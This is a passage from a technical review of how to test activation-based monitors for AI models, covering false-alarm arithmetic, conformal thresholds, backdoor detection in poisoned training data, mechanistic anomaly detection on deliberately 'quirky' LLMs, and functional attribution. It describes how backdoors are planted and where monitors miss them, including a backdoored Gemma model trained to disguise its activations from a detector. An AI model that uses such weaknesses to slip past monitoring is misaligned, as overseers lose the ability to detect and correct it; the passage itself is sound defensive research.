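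AUPRC and precision show how a monitor would perform in use only if events are about as common in the test data as they are in practice. Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2023), in *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection*, watched the distribution of activations in image models for signs of corrupted memory or images. They report about 96% precision and 98% recall, but their data contained about two faulty cases for every normal one. Those figures imply that the monitor raised false alarms on about 8% of normal cases. At the same recall and false-alarm rate, precision would be about 20% if 2% of cases were faulty.

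### Repeated checks

A monitor that checks every token or step can raise a false alarm at each one. With a 1% false-alarm rate per check, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 independent checks is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. To keep that chance at 5%, the developer would need a rate of about 0.05% per check. Neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores, so the actual chance is usually below 63%, but the developer would have to test the monitor on whole answers to find out how far below.

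Kramár and colleagues measured how prompt length affected their cyberattack probes. They set the thresholds without long prompts, then tested the probes on prompts that were mostly code and averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| How the probe combines tokens | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99% |
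| Highest moving average | 1.0% | 14% | 1.7% |
| Highest single-token scores | 1.1% | 82% | 0% |
| Highest weighted average over ten neighbouring tokens | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% |

Taking the highest score causes extra false alarms. Averaging over the whole prompt avoids them, but it dilutes a short attack until the probe misses it. The ten-token window is a compromise between the two, and the researchers chose it for their further experiments.

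A false-alarm rate per check is easier to judge once the developer converts it into time. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) does this for a monitor of data sampled every ten seconds. The monitor's threshold allows about one false alarm every three hours, or eight a day, which is a rate of roughly 0.1% per check. The average run length used for streaming kernel monitors expresses the interval between false alarms as a number of steps.

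### Screening in two stages

A common remedy is to have a slower, more accurate reviewer look at everything the monitor flags. Take a monitor with 90% detection and 1% false alarms, a reviewer with 95% detection and 2% false alarms, and one event in 10,000. Per million cases:

| | Real events flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Monitor, then reviewer | 85.5 | 200 | 30% |

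The reviewer has to examine only about 1% of cases, and detection falls only slightly. However, this calculation assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the monitor's. *Agentic Security* (2026) models dependent mistakes by having the reviewer repeat the monitor's mistake in some share of cases. If that share were one in ten, about 1,180 false alarms would remain after review and precision would be 7%.

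*Agentic Security* concludes that the reviewer should use a different kind of evidence, and that two prompts to the same model do not count as two checks. By the same reasoning, an entropy score and a Mahalanobis distance computed from the same layer would probably pair poorly as checks. A spectral monitor followed by a language model that reads the text is more promising, although a strange but harmless text could still cause a false alarm in both.

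Kramár and colleagues instead used a probe to decide the clear cases, both positive and negative, and passed only the uncertain ones to a language model. The probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash together made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars were wide.

### Setting a threshold from normal data

Conformal prediction adds a guarantee to the usual threshold, a high percentile of held-out normal scores. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, set out the procedure:

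1. Split the trusted data into two parts, and fit the monitor on one of them.
2. Score the n examples in the other part, the calibration set.
3. Score the new case, and count the calibration examples that look at least as unusual.
4. Add 1 to the count and divide by n + 1. The result is the conformal p-value.
5. Raise an alarm if the p-value is no higher than the chosen false-alarm rate.

If two of 99 calibration examples look more unusual than the new case, the p-value is 3/100, which triggers an alarm at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The method works for any score, because a new normal case is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. With n calibration examples, the p-value can't be lower than 1/(n + 1), so a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 examples.

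The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that if the calibration cases were shuffled together with a new normal case, no one could tell from the scores which case was new. The calibration data must therefore be separate from the fitting data, as with whitening. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) states this requirement explicitly.

Tokens or time steps from the same run are correlated, which breaks exchangeability. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) deals with this by giving each robot run a single summary score, so that only whole runs need to be exchangeable. If that summary is the highest score in the run, the threshold also accounts for repeated checks during the run. For example, with 99 normal runs, the developer sets the threshold at the fifth highest of the runs' maximum scores. A new normal run then has at most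 a 5% chance of triggering any alarm, however many steps it contains.

A fixed threshold can be a poor fit if normal scores rise or fall during a run. *FailureSpot* (2026) uses held-out successful robot runs to build a threshold that varies over time.

Bates and colleagues stress that the guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets, and a developer has just one. With 99 independent calibration examples and a 5% target, about one developer in ten would have a true false-alarm rate above 8%. A shared calibration set also makes the p-values of different cases dependent, which can distort tests that pool them to judge a whole batch. In one of their results, a standard pooling test with a nominal error rate of 5% has an actual error rate of 20.5% when there are three times as many new cases as calibration examples.

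### When normal data change

Conformal prediction gives no guarantee once normal inputs stop resembling the calibration set. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on robot models with a probe called VLA-TuG. Over 14 repetitions with different splits of the data, a conformal threshold met its false-alarm target in 57% to 71% of repetitions on familiar tasks and at most 21% on new ones.

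They then tried a stricter method that accepts a threshold only if the calibration data support two targets at once, one for false alarms and one for failures caught in time. For most targets, the method found no acceptable threshold in four to seven of the 14 repetitions. When it found one, both targets were met on every familiar task set, and the false-alarm target was met in 40% to 86% of cases on new tasks. When it finds none, the developer learns before deployment that the monitor isn't good enough.

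The scores themselves can also stop working when the task changes. Podolinsky and colleagues tested a score based on Mahalanobis distance that compares each activation with both successful and failed training runs. They measured the area under the curve of early detections against false alarms, up to a false-alarm rate of 40%, on a scale of 0 to 100. The distance score reached 71.2 on familiar tasks, the best of nine methods, but only 15.9 when the robot needed a new skill. Random alarms would score about 20 at best, so no choice of threshold would have made the distance score useful for new skills.

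If the score still separates normal from abnormal cases, the developer can recalibrate. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) warns that, without recalibration, thresholds set on earlier data misstate detection rates. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) gives more weight to the calibration scores most relevant to current conditions. However, if a model drifts slowly into a harmful state while the monitor keeps learning from recent activity, the monitor will come to classify that state as normal. Somebody therefore has to confirm that the new calibration data are normal.

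### How many runs a test needs

A monitor that raises no false alarm in 30 normal runs may still have a false-alarm rate near 10%. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the formula, which they derived for side effects in small drug trials. If an event never occurs in n independent trials, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate is

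1 − 0.05^(1/n)

or roughly 3/n. For 30 runs the limit is 9.5%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 runs without a false alarm, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995.

The same formula applies to missed events. A monitor that catches all ten failures in a test may still miss up to 26% of failures in use. To support a claim that it detects more than 95% of failures, it would have to catch 59 out of 59. The n in the formula counts independent runs, so thirty runs of 500 steps each give an n of 30, not 15,000.

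### Counting lead time

Researchers often average the lead time over only the failures that the monitor caught. A monitor that warns 100 steps ahead of two failures and misses eight others then has an average lead time of 100 steps. In *ReAP* (2026), which compares several robot monitors, one monitor had a longer average lead time than its rivals but caught relatively few failures. On another robot model, the monitors that warned earlier than ReAP's own raised substantially more false alarms.

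Comparing averages can also hide late alarms. *SAFE* (2025), an earlier robot monitor, plots the average detection time beside human annotators' estimates of when the failure happened. Suppose two runs fail at step 100, with alarms at steps 20 and 140. The average alarm time, step 80, looks early even though the second alarm came 40 steps after the failure.

Podolinsky and colleagues avoid both problems by measuring the share of all failures for which the first alarm came at or before the failure. Misses and late alarms both lower this share, but an alarm at the moment of failure still counts.

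Research on predicting epileptic seizures uses a stricter definition. *An end-to-end seizure prediction approach using long short-term memory network* uses two intervals: a minimum gap after the alarm, which gives the patient time to respond, and a following period in which the seizure must occur. If the seizure comes too soon or too late, the alarm counts as false. A developer watching for repetition loops could likewise require the loop to begin between 20 and 200 tokens after the alarm. The upper limit is needed because a monitor that fires at the start of every run would otherwise have the longest lead time.

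Some alarms will precede events by luck. *Scale Invariance Properties of Intracerebral EEG Improve Seizure Prediction* compares its method with a chance predictor, which on average catches a share of events equal to the share of time it spends in warning. If a monitor is in warning 30% of the time and ten events occur, the probability of catching at least five by chance is 15%, and the probability of catching at least six is about 5%. *Ambulatory seizure forecasting with a wrist-worn device* also moves the seizures to random times and checks whether the method still appears to work.

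Luck can inflate detection rates too. Some researchers use "point-adjusted" scoring, which gives credit for every step of an anomaly if the monitor flags any of them. A monitor that flags 1% of steps at random would get full credit for 63% of anomalies lasting 100 steps. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) cites two studies that found this scoring overstates how well near-random detectors perform.

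### A worked example: the OpenVLA robot study

*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, a June 2026 study by Mahato and Ren, illustrates most of these problems. Its monitor is a trained probe rather than a spectral or kernel score, but the same questions apply to all three.

The researchers ran OpenVLA on five simulated tasks, with 20 attempts at each. Covering part of the camera image with a black rectangle reduced successes from 57 to 17 out of 100. The researchers recorded one activation per step and trained the probe to recognise steps shortly before a failure. At layer 16, the probe separated the last 15 steps before failure from earlier steps in failed attempts with an AUROC of 0.972. A baseline that measured how much the robot's actions varied under small image changes scored 0.496, no better than guessing.

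The probe's AUPRC was 0.352, so on average only about a third of the steps it ranked as dangerous were in the window before a failure. That is still far better than chance, since versions of the probe that barely beat guessing scored about 0.035 in related runs.

Mahato and Ren set the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of step scores in clean attempts, where nothing covered the image. A warning required two steps in a row above the threshold, but clean attempts still averaged 3.32 separate warnings each. Much of this follows from setting the threshold per step, which puts 5% of clean steps above it. The length and frequency of the warnings imply that an attempt lasted about 380 steps, so about 19 steps per clean attempt exceeded the threshold.

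Some of those warnings may have been right, because 43 of the 100 clean attempts failed. But they can't all have been right. Even if each failure had two warnings in its last 15 steps, about as many as the alarm rule allows, that would account for only 86 of the roughly 332 warnings. The researchers also counted the warnings on the same attempts they had used to set the threshold, so the figure is not an estimate for new attempts.

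The AUROC may also be inflated, because the test attempts used the same starting object positions and random seed as the training attempts, so the probe may partly have recognised familiar episodes. When the researchers shifted the camera image instead of covering it, the AUROC fell to 0.689 and the AUPRC to 0.062, even though the starting positions were still the same. They tested three of the model's 32 layers and had not chosen layer 16 in advance. They acknowledge these limits and describe the result as retrospective separability, not prediction.

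The lead times give reason to be suspicious of long warnings. They come from attempts with the covered image, in which the robot paused during each warning. The "mean difference" monitor scores activations by their position along the line from the average activations in successful attempts to the average in failed ones.

| Monitor | AUROC | Lead time, steps | Warnings per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
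| Probe, layer 16 | 0.815 | 182 | 10.0 |
| Probe, layer 8 | 0.811 | 164 | 6.5 |
| Mean difference, layer 16 | 0.612 | 375 | 6.5 |
| Mean difference, layer 8 | 0.604 | 405 | 7.0 |

The weaker monitors have longer lead times. The researchers trained the probe to recognise the last 20 steps before failure, so a warning 182 steps ahead is probably a false alarm in an attempt that later happened to fail.

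Even the failure times are uncertain, because the software logs a stall when the robot has made too little progress over 25 steps. An alarm 15 steps before the logged time could come 10 steps after the robot got stuck.

### Designing a sound test

A test that avoids these problems would go roughly as follows:

1. Define the event and when it begins, and check a sample of the labels by hand without looking at the monitor's scores.
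2. Divide the data by whole runs, with different seeds and starting conditions in each part. Podolinsky and colleagues use 65% of runs from familiar tasks for training, 15% for choosing a version of the probe, 10% for calibration and 10% for testing, and they keep some tasks out of all four.
3. Fix the layer, the score, the threshold and the warning window before opening the test data.
4. Include normal runs, and report how many of them trigger any alarm. A test on failures alone invites the prosecutor's fallacy.
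5. Measure lead time from the alarm to the event, and report the share of all events that had a warning in time.
6. Compute confidence intervals by resampling whole runs.

The test also needs simple baselines. One should raise alarms at random and spend as much time in warning as the monitor does. Another should use only elapsed time or length, which classified repetition loops as well as a probe did. A third should use only the model's outputs, because the extra access needed to read activations is justified only if the monitor does better than this baseline.

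Complicated alarm rules also need a baseline. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compared a single calibrated threshold with a statistical test that learns how scores are distributed at each step. On maths problems, the simple threshold caught somewhat fewer wrong solutions but flagged them earlier, about halfway through. They did not mark where each solution first went wrong, so these alarms may have come after the mistake. The choice of signal mattered more than the alarm rule. With false alarms on about 30% of correct solutions, a separate model trained to check each step caught more than 90% of the wrong ones, while the writing model's own token probabilities caught about half.

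## Can a monitor pick out a single unusual input?

A single activation has no spectrum, so a monitor can evaluate it only by comparing it with activations from other inputs, either trusted examples or the rest of an unlabelled batch. The first spectral detectors compared inputs within a batch to clean up training data.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding mislabelled examples to a training set, such as pictures of planes with one recoloured pixel and the label "bird". A model trained on them calls almost any plane with that pixel a bird. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, found that planted pictures leave a trace in the covariance of the trained model's activations. They call this trace a spectral signature, and use it as follows:

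1. Train the network on the suspect data.
2. For each label, record every training picture's activation at a late layer and subtract the label's mean.
3. Find the direction in which these activations vary most.
4. Score each picture by its squared distance from the mean along that direction.
5. Remove the highest-scoring pictures from every label and retrain from scratch.

The pixel is a strong clue to the label, so training amplifies it. Adding planted plane pictures to the bird pictures raised the largest singular value of the bird activations from 1,194 to 1,613. Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training pictures with ten labels. In their main results, the backdoor worked on 74% to 99.9% of test pictures before filtering. After filtering and retraining, its success rate was within one percentage point of the rate for a model trained on clean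 data.

The method removes the same number of pictures from every label, 1.5 times the assumed number of planted pictures, instead of using a threshold. If the assumed number is 500, it removes 750 per label, or 7,500 in total, and at least 7,000 of those are clean. So it discards at least 14% of the clean pictures, and at most 7% of the pictures it removes are planted. This barely affected the retrained model's accuracy, but a monitor that flagged 14% of normal inputs to a running model would be a serious nuisance.

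Tran and colleagues also prove that the score separates planted from clean examples if the two groups' means are at least √(6/ε) standard deviations apart, measured in the direction of greatest spread, where ε is the planted share of the examples with a given label. This gap is about 11 standard deviations when ε is 5% and 24 when it is 1%. Smaller gaps may also work, since Tran and colleagues did not try to tighten the constant. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models trained on computer code.

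### The quantum entropy score

The 2018 method often fails when there are fewer planted pictures. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) planted 125 pictures with a single-pixel trigger, and the backdoor worked on 63% of test pictures. After filtering with the 2018 method, it worked on 83%, because the filter had removed clean pictures instead of planted ones. The filter used only the direction with the most variance, but the planted pictures differed from the clean ones along a direction with little variance.

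Whitening fixes this, but it normally requires trusted data, which the defender here does not have. SPECTRE estimates the clean statistics from the poisoned data itself:

1. Project the activations onto their top principal directions, because 5,000 pictures per label are too few to estimate a 4,096-dimensional covariance.
2. Estimate the mean and covariance of the clean majority with a method that limits the influence of outliers.
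3. Whiten all the activations with these estimates, so that clean data have a variance of about 1 in every direction.
4. Compute the variance λ of the whole whitened batch along each of its principal directions. Anything above 1 is excess.
5. Give each direction the weight exp(α(λ − 1)/(λ_max − 1)), then rescale the weights to add up to 1.
6. Score each picture by the weighted sum of its squared coordinates.

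This is the quantum entropy score. Despite its name, it is a weighted squared distance and has little to do with spectral entropy. The constant α sets how strongly the score favours directions with excess variance. Take the whitened batch from the earlier example, with variances of 3, 1, 1 and 1, and two inputs that each lie 3 units from the mean:

| α | Weight on the direction with variance 3 | Score of an input along that direction | Score of an input along another direction |
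|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 95% | 8.5 | 0.16 |
| Infinite | 100% | 9 | 0 |

When α is 0, the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by the number of directions. When α is infinite, it is the 2018 score applied to whitened data. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4 throughout. When they planted 500 pictures with one trigger pixel, the score missed 3 of them at α = 0, none at α = 4 and 118 at infinite α. When they divided 62 pictures among three different trigger pixels, it missed 22 at α = 0 and 5 at each of the other two settings.

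The robust covariance estimate in step 2 greatly improves detection. Of the 125 pictures in the single-pixel attack, the score detected none without whitening, 51 after whitening with the ordinary covariance, and 124 after whitening with the robust estimate.

SPECTRE also removes a quota of 1.5 times the assumed number of planted pictures, but only from the label that looks most suspicious, so at least a third of its alarms are false by design. In the single-pixel attack, it flagged about 188 pictures, of which about 64 were clean, a false-alarm rate of 1.3% among clean pictures with that label. It would remove the same quota from a dataset with no planted pictures.

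### Odd inputs and odd reasons

In 2022 Paul Christiano proposed a more ambitious goal in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Suppose a model predicts what security cameras in a vault will show. It normally predicts a picture of a diamond because the diamond will still be there. In an unusual case, it predicts the same picture because a thief will tamper with the cameras. A mechanistic anomaly detector should flag the unusual case.

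Looking for abnormal processing differs from looking for strange inputs because, as Christiano points out, a model may handle an innocuous input abnormally or a strange one normally. Christiano proposed finding an explanation of the model's normal behaviour and testing whether it still holds for each new input, but did not yet have an adequate definition of "explanation". Backdoors were a suggested test case, because the researcher knows that two different mechanisms are present.

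Most experiments since then have taken a shortcut and assumed that abnormal processing produces statistically unusual activations.

### The quirky-model experiments

Johnston and colleagues tested the shortcut on versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B that they had trained to give correct answers for "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule for "Bob". Their results cover five arithmetic tasks and five others: city populations, which hemisphere a city is in, the sentiment of a text, whether one sentence follows from another, and science questions.

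In an earlier version of the test, every normal prompt contained the name "Alice" and every anomalous one "Bob", so a detector could succeed just by detecting that "Alice" was missing. EleutherAI, the research group behind the experiments, reports an average AUROC of 0.95 for that version. Johnston and colleagues replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones. Trusted prompts used the first four Alice-like names, and test prompts used the last twelve of each kind. After the change, Mahalanobis distance on Mistral did no better on any task except modular addition, and in many cases it did much worse.

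They also shifted the normal data by drawing trusted questions from the easiest quarter of each dataset and test questions from the hardest, so a detector had to flag Bob without flagging questions just for being hard. The table shows average AUROC with the scores from all layers combined. The local outlier factor flags an activation if trusted activations are sparser around it than around its nearest neighbours.

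| Score | What it needs | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum entropy | Trusted data and the unlabelled test set | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Local outlier factor | Trusted data | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Trusted data | 0.816 | 0.741 |

These averages hide a split between arithmetic and everything else.

| Task | Quantum entropy, Mistral | Quantum entropy, Llama | Mahalanobis, Llama |
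|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (average) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| City populations | 1.000 | 0.538 | 0.491 |
| Hemispheres | 1.000 | 0.622 | 0.517 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.789 | 0.541 |
| Sentence inference | 0.814 | 0.571 | 0.532 |
| Science questions | 0.637 | 0.386 | 0.365 |

On Llama, quantum entropy scored perfectly on arithmetic but averaged 0.58 on the other tasks, so its overall average of 0.791 is not typical of either group. Three of the low scores are partly explained by Llama never properly learning Bob's rule for hemispheres, sentence inference or science questions, which left little abnormal behaviour to find. Without those tasks, quantum entropy's average would be 0.90. But Llama did learn the rule for the other two low-scoring tasks, sentiment and city populations, and on city populations quantum entropy was barely better than guessing. EleutherAI concluded that a model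 can develop abnormal behaviour of practical importance that these methods do not reliably detect, and gave the work lower priority.

The science questions had a separate flaw. Over 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the trusted data and "false" in the test data. Llama's AUROC on these questions was below 0.5, so normal prompts tended to score as more unusual than anomalous ones. An extreme shift in the normal data is one likely cause.

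A detector can also succeed for the wrong reason. Mistral barely learned to treat Bob differently in modular addition, yet quantum entropy separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly. It must have detected a difference in the activations other than a change in behaviour, perhaps the type of name. The same doubt applies to questions on which Alice and Bob give the same answer, where quantum entropy scored 0.926 for Mistral, against 0.964 where the answers differ. Christiano's proposal calls for this ability to tell two mechanisms apart when their output is the same, but a detector of Bob-like names would score similarly.

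Johnston and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate at any threshold. If scores on Llama's sentiment task followed bell curves of equal width, the AUROC of 0.789 would mean catching about 30% of Bob prompts at a 5% false-alarm rate.

### How far apart the two modes are

Johnston and colleagues found that the best predictor of a detector's success was the squared distance between the average Alice activation and the average Bob activation, divided by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama had lower ratios than Mistral.

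The sampling theory from earlier gives about the same range. If all 4,096 directions had equal variance, a ratio of 0.01 would correspond to a shift of about 6 standard deviations, and Mahalanobis distance would have an AUROC of about 0.62. A ratio of 0.1 would correspond to about 20 standard deviations and an AUROC of 0.999. In real activations, variance differs greatly between directions, so the match may be partly luck. Still, it suggests that many failures come from a weak signal spread over too many dimensions, which a more sophisticated distance formula may not fix.

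The ratio is no help in deciding whether to trust a monitor before deployment, because computing it requires examples of the anomaly.

### Why access to a batch helps

Mahalanobis distance weights all directions equally after adjusting for normal spread. Quantum entropy gives more weight to directions in which the test batch has gained variance. If all the anomalies share one mechanism, as Bob's answers do, they shift activations in a similar direction, and their combined effect on the variance reveals that direction. EleutherAI notes that this advantage could disappear if every anomaly were of a new kind.

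The gain also depends on the scoring formula. On Mistral, two other scores that used the whole batch, a likelihood ratio and a mixture of two Gaussians, averaged 0.828 and 0.778, about the same as Mahalanobis distance or worse.

Bob prompts were common in the test data, which favours any batch method because common shifts add much more variance than rare ones. A batch method is therefore unlikely to reach 0.936 when the batch has only a few mild anomalies, although SPECTRE did find 57 of 62 planted pictures among 5,000 clean ones.

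A batch method is also poorly suited to early warning because it needs many anomalous inputs to find the right direction, so it will probably miss the first one. Johnston and colleagues therefore distinguish an offline setting, where the aim is to catch more of a recurring problem over time, from an online setting, where the monitor must catch the problem the first time it occurs. The online scores are a better measure of early warning, and on average they are lower.

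### The best layer, chosen afterwards

Results for single layers vary widely. One detector scored each input using attribution patching, which estimates how much the model's preference between "yes" and "no" would change if parts of a layer were replaced with their average activations. On Llama's sentiment task, its AUROC with Mahalanobis scoring was 0.322 with all layers combined and 0.809 at layer 31. Reporting only layer 31 would make the detector look useful, but its AUROC at that layer was 0.384 on the science questions.

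Picking the best of many layers inflates the score even when no layer contains a signal. With 100 normal and 100 anomalous test inputs, a useless detector's AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.04. The highest AUROC among 32 independent layers would average about 0.58. Real layers are correlated, which reduces this effect. A developer with no labelled anomalies also cannot tell which layer is best. Combining layers avoids the choice and can work better than using a single layer. For quantum entropy on Mistral's sentiment task, the AUROC averaged 0.746 across single layers and reached 0.975 when they were combined.

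### Different detectors, similar results

A developer could combine two detectors that made different mistakes. Johnston and colleagues compared detectors across tasks and layers, and found that the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor and 0.99 with that of a detector based on a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a short list of active features, and this detector counted features that had never been active on trusted data.

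These correlations show that the detectors succeed and fail on the same tasks, which gives little reason to expect much from combining them, although they could still flag different inputs.

Attribution patching was more distinct, with a correlation of 0.60, and it sometimes did modestly better than chance where activations did not, but combining it with activations did not help. In EleutherAI's earlier analysis of Mistral, which gives somewhat different averages from the later paper, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.871 on activations and 0.805 on attribution estimates. Joining the two sets of numbers gave 0.850, and averaging the two scores gave 0.843. EleutherAI says that none of its attribution methods consistently beat detectors that use only activations.

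More elaborate descriptions of normal activations did no better than plain Mahalanobis distance either. On Llama, plain Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.741, while the two sparse-autoencoder scores averaged 0.737 and 0.729. A normalising flow, which learns a reversible transformation of activations into a simple distribution, reached 0.737 when followed by Mahalanobis distance and 0.581 on its own.

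### Functional attribution

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid activations altogether. They disturb the model's weights slightly and check whether a new input reacts in the same way as trusted ones:

1. Record the model's own answer to every trusted input and to the new input.
2. Make a long series of small random changes to the weights, using a separate set of trusted data to keep the model working normally.
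3. After each change, compute the loss on every recorded answer. This gives each input a trace, a list of losses.
4. Compute the correlation between the new input's trace and each trusted trace.
5. Average the correlations, and raise an alarm if the average is low.

Suppose a trusted input has losses of 1, 3, 2 and 4 after four changes. If a new input has losses of 2, 4, 3 and 5, its correlation with the trusted input is 1, which suggests that both depend on the same weights. If its losses are 3, 4, 1 and 2, the correlation is 0.

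This method is effectively a kernel monitor. For small changes, the covariance between two traces is approximately a weighted dot product of the two inputs' loss gradients, which makes it closely related to the neural tangent kernel. The weighting favours changes to the network's weights that hardly affect its behaviour on trusted data. Keenan and colleagues argue that a stealthy backdoor must rely on such changes, because otherwise it would damage normal performance. In a toy network with about 12,500 weights, 208 directions accounted for 90% of the squared gradient for clean inputs, compared with 1,605 for backdoored inputs. They caution that larger models may differ.

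On language models, the method was compared with two spectral baselines: Mahalanobis distance and a version of it that first rescales activations to equal length. The models gave a hostile reply when a prompt contained a codeword or, in one case, when a short biography showed that the user was a software engineer. The table gives AUROC.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | Rescaled Mahalanobis | Functional attribution |
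|---|---|---|---|
| Codeword, Gemma 2 2B, after 1,024 training examples | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Codeword, Gemma 2 2B, after 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.953 | 1.000 |
| Codeword, Llama 3.1 8B, after 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer, Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.982 |
| Codeword, Gemma 2 2B trained to disguise its activations | 0.660 | 0.853 | 1.000 |

The improvement is largest where the spectral scores are weakest. The comparison is less fair for the disguised model, because its training penalised high scores from a Mahalanobis detector. An attacker might also weaken functional attribution by training against it.

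Keenan and colleagues give no false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold. Each test used at most 313 normal prompts, so even a test with no false alarms would show only that the rate is below about 1%. They also left out prompts on which the backdoor failed.

The image results are harder to compare with spectral monitors, because none of the seven baselines was spectral. The measure was the defence effectiveness rating, which rises when a defence stops attacks and falls when it reduces accuracy. Doing nothing scores 0.5. Across 25 combinations of attack and dataset, with 5% of the training data poisoned, the best version that checks inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, against 0.83 for the best baseline. A defence that stopped an otherwise certain attack every time, but lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points by rejecting normal images, would also score 0.93. The researchers chose each threshold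 afterwards to maximise the rating, so a real deployment would probably do worse. With only 0.1% of the data poisoned, the averages fell to 0.63 and 0.59.

They also tried the quirky addition task, where Bob adds one to the first digit of each sum and so believes that 12 + 14 = 36. One version of the method, which uses the whole test set, separated Alice from Bob perfectly. But activation scores were already near-perfect on arithmetic, and this test had no shift from easy to hard questions. The result therefore doesn't show whether the method would work for Llama on the city populations task, where the spectral scores failed.

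The main drawback is computing time. On one H100, a high-end AI processor, scoring took about 12 seconds per prompt for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B. The activation baselines took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. At 26 seconds each, scoring a million prompts a day would require about 300 H100s running continuously.

Keenan and colleagues suggest two-stage screening, with a low-compute activation monitor as the first stage. But Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 0.554 on the software-engineer backdoor, which implies that it would pass only about 7% of triggered prompts to the second stage at a 5% false-alarm rate, assuming bell-shaped scores. Functional attribution also needs the model's answer to compute a loss, so it can raise an alarm only after the model has answered, while an activation monitor can score the prompt before the model writes its first word.

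## Can a spectrum warn that an answer or action is going wrong?

A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or unsupported by the model's source material. It often follows an ordinary prompt, so a monitor that scores only the prompt may detect nothing unusual. Spectral monitors for hallucination therefore use activations from the answer, and most need the whole answer before they can score it.

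### Measuring disagreement among answers

EigenScore, which Chen and colleagues introduced in *INSIDE*, assumes that a model gives similar answers each time when it knows the answer and different ones when it is guessing. The method has five steps:

1. Sample ten answers to the same question.
2. For each answer, take the last token's activation at the middle layer and subtract the average of that activation's own coordinates.
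3. Form the ten-by-ten matrix of dot products between these activations.
4. Add 0.001 to each eigenvalue, take the logarithms and average them.
5. Raise an alarm if the result is high.

Chen and colleagues call this a covariance matrix, although it has one row per answer, like a kernel matrix. To see how the score behaves, suppose every activation has length 1 after step 2, repeated answers have the same activation, and different answers have activations at right angles to each other.

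| Ten answers | Eigenvalues | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 10 and nine zeros | −5.99 |
| Nine the same, one different | 9, 1 and eight zeros | −5.31 |
| Five of one, five of another | 5, 5 and eight zeros | −5.20 |
| All different | Ten ones | 0.00 |

One answer that differs from the rest raises the score almost as much as an even split does, because the score depends mostly on the number of distinct answers.

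Chen and colleagues tested three models with about 7 to 13 billion parameters. On three of four question sets, EigenScore had an AUROC of 0.765 to 0.838, compared with 0.712 to 0.774 for lexical similarity, which measures how many words the sampled answers share. On the fourth, where most answers are one or two words long, perplexity did slightly better than EigenScore. Perplexity is high when the model gives its own words a low probability, and it can be computed from a single answer.

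EigenScore needs ten complete answers, so it can't warn that an answer is about to go wrong. At best, an operator could use it to withhold the answer before a user reads it.

### Loose labels and answer length

These results also depend on how the researchers decided which answers were wrong. Chen and colleagues used two automatic rules. One of them, ROUGE-L, counts an answer as correct if it shares enough words with a reference answer. A correct answer written as a long sentence can fail that test when the reference is only a name.

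*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared overlap labels with labels from the language model GPT-4o-mini. Human annotators checked 200 answers, chosen to cover cases where the two methods disagreed. They confirmed 74% of the hallucinations that GPT-4o-mini flagged and 40% of those that the overlap rule flagged. The table shows how the AUROC of three detectors changed on NQ-Open, a set of real search questions. Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how evenly they are spread over the groups.

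| Score | Llama, overlap labels | Llama, GPT-4o-mini labels | Mistral, overlap labels | Mistral, GPT-4o-mini labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.816 | 0.686 | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Effective rank | 0.825 | 0.632 | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.778 | 0.742 | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Both spectral scores lost much more than semantic entropy did, probably because of answer length. The overlap rule tends to mark long answers wrong, and EigenScore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral. Longer answers can differ from one another in more ways, so they tend to get higher scores whether or not they are true.

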